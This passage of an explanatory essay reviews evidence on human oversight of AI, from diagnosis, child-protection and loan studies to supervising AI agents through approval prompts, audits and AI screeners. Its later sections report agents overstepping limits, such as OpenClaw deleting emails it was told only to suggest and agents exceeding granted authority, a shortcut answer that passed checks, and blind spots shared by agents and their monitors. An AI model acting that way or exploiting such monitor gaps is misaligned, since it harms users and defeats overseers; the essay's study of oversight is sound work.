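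The simulation also left out much of what physicians know and the AI doesn't. In an earlier version of the test, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), physicians typed their questions to a language model that held the full case file and replied in clinical language. If they ordered a medical test that the published case didn't mention, the model invented a plausible result. Physicians didn't have to examine a patient, notice that the patient looked worse than the test results suggested, or decide whether to believe the patient's account.

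None of the patients in the journal's cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. These matter a great deal in a clinic, where most headaches have no serious cause. A system that is excellent at finding rare diseases might order needless tests for people who don't have one.

The physicians were also at a disadvantage. In the earlier version, 21 generalists, 17 of them in primary care, got 20% of cases right without colleagues or search engines. In practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. The rules of the test affect the gap, since physicians gained 14 points from references in the 2026 results. But the AI was still 47 points ahead of physicians with references on the very hard cases and 33 points ahead on the more typical ones, so neither the lack of references nor the choice of rare diseases can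 explain the whole gap.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. If the researchers can also establish the right diagnoses, they could count how often only the physician was right. The calculation above uses an assumed figure for this.

### A faulty risk score in child protection

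In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving workers on its child-protection hotline a risk score to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For each child in a report, the software predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from home and whether someone would report the child again. It turned the predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest. If a child's score for removal was 18 or more, the software flagged the report for investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

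The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of a family's real records, so workers had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and studied what workers had done with 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but the wrong ones let the researchers see how workers responded to errors that would have been unethical to introduce deliberately.

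Workers were good at spotting reports whose scores were too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. The investigations suggest that they chose well, since social workers accepted more than half of the investigated families in the first group for services, compared with 15% of those in the second.

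Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the software wrongly flagged a report, they closed it without an investigation 43% of the time, compared with 34% for all flagged reports, so a wrong flag made them only somewhat more likely to disagree. Some disagreements with correct flags may have been sensible, because workers also had to consider recent investigations and the county's limited staff.

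De-Arteaga and colleagues spoke to county staff about what had made the corrections possible. Workers had heard the call, and they could look up the family's correct history in the county's records even when the software had read it as zero. They had also learned to assess reports before the score existed. The tool displayed only a number. The researchers suggest that showing the data behind it might have exposed the fault, or might have led workers to think they didn't need to open the records.

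This is encouraging evidence that people can catch one type of error, when software misreads a record and they have the original. If the software had read every record correctly but given some the wrong weights, workers would have had no correct weights to compare them with. The study also measures most decisions against the score the model should have displayed, which is only a prediction. Some recalculated scores differed because the county had learned more about the family since the call, such as who the alleged abuser was.

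The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. Someone who ignored the scores and judged each call on its merits would also have investigated more of the families with wrongly low scores. But they did not ignore the tool completely. Among reports whose correct score warranted a flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. They may have relied on the score mainly when the call left them unsure, which is how the county meant them to use it. Either way, the fault did less harm than it would have if the software had made the decisions.

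Workers also seem to have chosen cases better with the tool than they had alone. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%. There was no random assignment, so other changes at the county could have contributed.

Racial gaps did not clearly grow or shrink, though the share of reports that workers investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. These shares don't show whether mistaken decisions were equally common for both groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that workers, unlike the judges in Kentucky, resisted high scores more often for one race or for poorer neighbourhoods.

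### When a banker approves the advice

A German savings bank let researchers test whether bankers improve an AI's investment advice and whether customers care whether a banker is involved. The investments were personal loans that customers could fund.

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained a model on about 1.06 million past loans, using seven facts about each, such as its size, its purpose and the borrower's income. The model predicted defaults with 73% accuracy. Twenty-seven experienced bankers then assessed ten loans each. For each loan, they saw the same seven facts, made a recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating and then made a final recommendation. They earned money for being right.

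The bankers' final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the AI's. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.23), and the data are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about eight points worse to two points better. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice, but the bankers did not improve it much either.

The bankers' recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases, and one side was right each time because the only choices were to invest or not. A three-point loss means that, out of 100 recommendations, the bankers corrected about 13 or 14 of the AI's errors and changed about 16 or 17 of its right answers to wrong ones, roughly the same result as settling the disagreements by coin toss.

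The researchers then showed advice on ten of the loans to customers at two branches, and analysed the decisions of 130 customers. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each loan, saw the advice and decided again. The bank chose some customers by lottery and paid out on one of their decisions. Some customers were told that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the banker's advice but was not told about the AI.

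On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when they knew a banker had worked on it and 68% when they thought it came from the AI alone. Mentioning the AI alongside the banker made no significant difference, so customers don't seem to have reasoned that a banker and an AI would be more accurate together. A further online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement made people feel more comfortable with the advice. The effect was stronger for riskier loans.

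Following the advice more closely left customers better off in this experiment because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. But the banker's involvement would also have led more people to follow bad advice. This somewhat supports Green's argument that human oversight can make an algorithm look safer than it is. It also means a bank can't treat customers' trust as evidence that its reviewers are catching errors.

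### Giving loan evaluators more to work with

Lu and Zhang got a better result from human review in *1 + 1 > 2?* (2024), a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much applicant information the evaluators could see, whether the evaluators worked with a machine-learning model, and whether the model explained its assessments.

Evaluators achieved a lower default rate than the model alone only when they had both extensive information and explanations. Lu and Zhang report that predictions also became more accurate, which matters because a lender can lower its default rate just by refusing more people.

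They think the explanations prompted evaluators to reconsider the application. An evaluator who saw which facts had influenced the model could compare them with details it had not used, and sometimes correct its mistake. This may be why explanations helped here but did little in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where people had no additional information to compare them with.

When evaluators had both extensive information and explanations, their review made decisions more accurate and narrowed the gap between men and women. But the study covered one company, and evaluators achieved this under only one of the conditions that Lu and Zhang tested.

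### What people needed in order to help

The bankers and the microloan evaluators both reviewed loans, but the bankers had only the seven facts that the model had already learned to use from a million examples, so their experience gave them little to add. The microloan evaluators had more information, and the call workers in Allegheny County had the phone call and the correct records. In these studies, access to information that the AI lacked or had misread seems to have mattered more than professional experience.

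Extra information was not enough by itself. The microloan evaluators could use theirs only with the explanations, and the radiologists with clinical histories still combined their judgement badly with the AI's estimate. People also need to be able to tell which of the AI's outputs their information is relevant to. A call worker who hears about a child's injuries and sees a low score has an obvious reason to disagree, while a radiologist looking at a faint shadow has no such obvious reason to doubt a 60% estimate.

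People can sometimes contribute without extra information, as the physicians did in the study by Zöller and colleagues. But a formula combined the answers in that study, so no physician had to decide when to trust a model. Radiologists in MASAI also didn't have to choose between two readers and an AI on every scan, although the trial can't show how much their own reading added to the AI's.

The comparison across settings is rough because the studies differ in much more than the information people had. The radiology and microloan experiments are the most useful evidence here, since each varied the information within a single setting. Both suggest that organisations should look at what their reviewers can see before blaming them for trusting the AI too much or too little.

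Workers with access to the original records could still catch a fault like Allegheny's, even if a county gave a newer model the recording of the call.

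## Approving and supervising the actions of AI agents

A loan officer or radiologist who reviews an AI's output usually has one answer to accept or change. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a whole task, such as tidying an inbox, ordering supplies or repairing a program, and chooses the steps itself. In Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, each user instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100, according to the company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

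Reading everything AI agents write can take more time than people have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

An agent's early error can also cause later ones. Suppose a shop has an agent refund overcharged customers, and the agent reads the wrong column of a spreadsheet. It calculates 300 refunds from that column, pays them and emails the customers. Each payment matches the agent's list and each email matches its payment, so someone approving them one at a time sees nothing wrong. The mistake happened in a step that looked too minor to check. By the time anyone notices, the shop can't unsend the emails and may struggle to get the money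 back.

People may also be approving work they couldn't have done themselves. Among Claude Code sessions that produced code, 29% of those run by people outside software jobs ended with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 34% of those run by people in software jobs. A lawyer can therefore get a working script from an agent without knowing whether a command they are asked to approve will delete a folder.

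### How much a person can approve

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour, one in 100 is harmful, and a person spends ten seconds reviewing each one. An hour's actions then take about 33 minutes to review. Over an eight-hour day, the person makes 1,600 decisions in about 4 hours 27 minutes, looking for 16 harmful actions.

| Correction rate | Harmful actions stopped per day | Harmful actions let through | Review time per harmful action stopped |
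|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.4 | 1.6 | 19 minutes |
| 50% | 8 | 8 | 33 minutes |
| 14% | 2.2 | 13.8 | 2 hours |
| 5% | 0.8 | 15.2 | 5.6 hours |

Even a reviewer who stops 90% of the harmful actions will let at least one through on about four days out of five. Ten seconds is also little time to understand an unfamiliar command. If each action took a minute to check, one agent would need more than three reviewers.

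The reviewer will also block some harmless actions, but often the agent then only has to retry. If allowing a harmful action is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the correction rate only has to be about equal to the spoiling rate, instead of 99 times as high, so even a mediocre reviewer can reduce the total harm. Whether that reduction justifies spending more than half of someone's working day on review depends on how bad the harm is.

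### Four ways to supervise an agent

An organisation doesn't have to approve everything. The table applies four forms of supervision to the same eight-hour day.

| | When the person acts | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Before each of 1,600 actions | 4 h 27 min, at ten seconds each |
| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | While the agent works | Up to 8 h |
| Approval of irreversible actions only | Before about 13 actions | 1 h 4 min, at five minutes each |
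| Audit afterwards | After the actions take effect | 2 h 40 min to check a tenth of them, at one minute each |

Only the two kinds of approval put a human in the loop in the strict sense. A person who monitors an agent can let harmless actions go ahead, but has to notice a harmful one and react before it finishes. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who leads work at Meta on making AI behave as intended, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for permission, but it began deleting them. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

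Yue had required approval before any action only through an instruction to the model, which apparently lost that instruction while condensing a large inbox. An approval rule is much more dependable if software outside the model blocks the action until the person agrees. SmarterArticles also reports a study in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of test runs.

Approving only irreversible actions is a form of deferral based on an action's consequences instead of the AI's certainty. The figure of 13 a day comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined nearly a million actions by its customers' agents and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. A person can spend five minutes on each of the 13 and finish in about an hour. In the refund example, five minutes might be long enough to compare the list of payments with the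 original spreadsheet.

It is hard to tell which actions are irreversible. Deleting a file is harmless if there is a backup, but publishing a confidential report can do lasting damage even if someone removes it a minute later. Anthropic's estimate came from a model that read each action separately, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version. An agent that handles customer emails would take irreversible actions far more often.

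An audit comes too late to prevent harm, though it may still allow repair. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes "control", which is used before or during operation to prevent failures, from "oversight", which can detect and remedy them later. An audit of a random tenth of the day's actions would include only 1.6 of the 16 harmful ones on average, so it is better suited to estimating how often an agent goes wrong than to finding each harmful action. It works only if the auditor can tell from the records what happened.

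### Right answers reached the wrong way

Checking only the result would take less time than checking every action, but it can miss important errors. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them.

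That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had reached its answer. With a different set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong result.

Another error was harder to see. The agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, it can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but the labels no longer match the fly's movements.

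Reading the full record of agents' messages is impractical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to answer a simple question: which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east? The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

For a quicker check, the laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong. The check takes seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it, and it wouldn't reveal a shift of one frame.

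Passi and Singh conclude that people can supervise an agent only if they know its limits, can see what it is doing, can control it and can intervene in time. They argue that developers mostly provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, which are of little use to people who can't tell when to intervene. They want developers to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. Organisations that use agents should decide who may stop one, revoke its access or make it redo the work, and give those people time to do so.

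People can also prevent some errors by setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts, which Passi and Singh call steering. But the more of the method a scientist has to spell out, the less work the agent saves.

These cases show that checking results can fail, but not how often. The laboratory team examined runs after they had finished, so the report also has little direct evidence about how well people monitor an agent while it works.

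### What users do with approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97% and suggests that many users approve requests without reading them. The approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99% of actions.

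An experiment described in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on code in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. An agent that takes 200 actions an hour and asks permission for each would reach 50 requests in 15 minutes.

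The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary use. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers to begin with. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in customers leaving its agents running.

People did much better in a browser game described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026). Players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure, and the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. But about a third of all commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. Some players also blocked almost everything. Although 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% of players did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

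Frequent requests can also lead people to turn approval off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests, and almost half of active users of its command-line version had written rules that automatically allow certain commands. Most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run.

In its February study of autonomy, Anthropic interprets the behaviour of experienced users more favourably, suggesting that they stop approving each step and instead watch for moments when they are needed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% after 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.)

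That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. Only about a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Nobody measured how many harmful actions these users missed.

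People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval and 3% of its requests to take individual actions. An organisation could therefore ask people to approve a plan and leave most of the steps to the agent. The person reviewing the refund plan would see which column the agent meant to use, if the plan mentioned it.

But people who review an agent's plans may still adopt its preferences. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts use an AI agent to analyse data and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four choices, each between two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to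 justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

This shows that an expert can make every important choice and still contribute little independent judgement. It isn't evidence that the analysts missed errors, because neither option was wrong. The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less clear and could have been due to chance.

Anthropic argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor agents and intervene, rather than require approval of every action. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that adding a person isn't enough, but contend that the design of current agents prevents effective supervision and that using them erodes the skills people need to supervise them. The evidence on approval prompts supports Anthropic's objection to requiring approval of every action,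 but doesn't establish that monitoring works better.

### Letting another AI screen the actions

Developers increasingly have a second AI check an agent's actions and refer only a few to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system OpenAI built for its programming agent, Codex. In an illustration based on use inside the company, Codex took 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. The second AI checked the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and asked the user about the other three. Without the second AI, Codex would have asked the user about all 720.

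Anthropic's version, called auto mode, first lets through actions that can't do much damage, such as reading files. A fast check flags anything suspicious among the rest, and a slower check examines the flagged actions. The checks see the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade them that a dangerous action is safe. If the system blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it asks the user.

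Adding the second check greatly reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Anthropic found that with the fast check alone, the screener blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With both checks, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the harmful ones. In the example with 1,600 actions a day, the second check would cut false alarms from about 135 to six. Users might well switch off a screener that raised 135 false alarms a day.

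With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed. The screener may be worse at catching those.

In the experiment with paid testers, the screener blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the people did. At that rate, it would stop about 14 of the 16 harmful actions in a day. Even if a person spent a minute reviewing each action it blocked, including the six false alarms, the review would take about 20 minutes instead of four and a half hours.

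For this kind of work, a good screener looks clearly better than a person clicking through hundreds of requests, but not necessarily better than an expert carefully checking a few important actions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When the screener misses the same things

A screener, like a human reviewer, helps less when its errors overlap with the agent's. An agent already avoids many actions it detects as harmful, and a screener trained on similar data may miss the harmful actions that remain. Anthropic and OpenAI both use their own models to screen their agents.

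Suppose that 80 of an agent's 100 harmful actions are careless slips, and the screener catches 95% of them. The other 20 come from a mistaken assumption that both models make, for example that nobody depends on a database labelled "test", and the screener catches 10% of those. The screener then catches 78 of the 100 harmful actions, but it would score 95% on a test that planted only careless slips.

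Anthropic's results fit this pattern but don't prove it. The screener missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of real cases of the agent overstepping its permission, but these were different kinds of action. Anthropic also found a more specific reason for most of the real misses it examined, which was that the screener recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

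People can also miss the same dangerous commands that a screener misses. The screener in the experiment with paid testers let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of them. If their mistakes had been independent of the screener's, they would have stopped about 16. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both. Having these testers check everything the screener approved would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

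A screener from another company might share fewer of the agent's errors. An organisation can also have people audit a random sample of the actions the screener approved. But if fewer than two harmful actions a day get through, a perfect auditor would have to check about 900 approved actions, on average, to find one. Planting harmful actions among the agent's real actions takes less work.

Fixed limits on what the agent can do don't depend on either model's judgement. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's screener can be misled, and that it never sees what Codex does inside the sandbox. The sandbox's limits therefore matter as much as the screener's quality. In the refund example, the shop could let the agent prepare payments but give it no access to the account that sends them.
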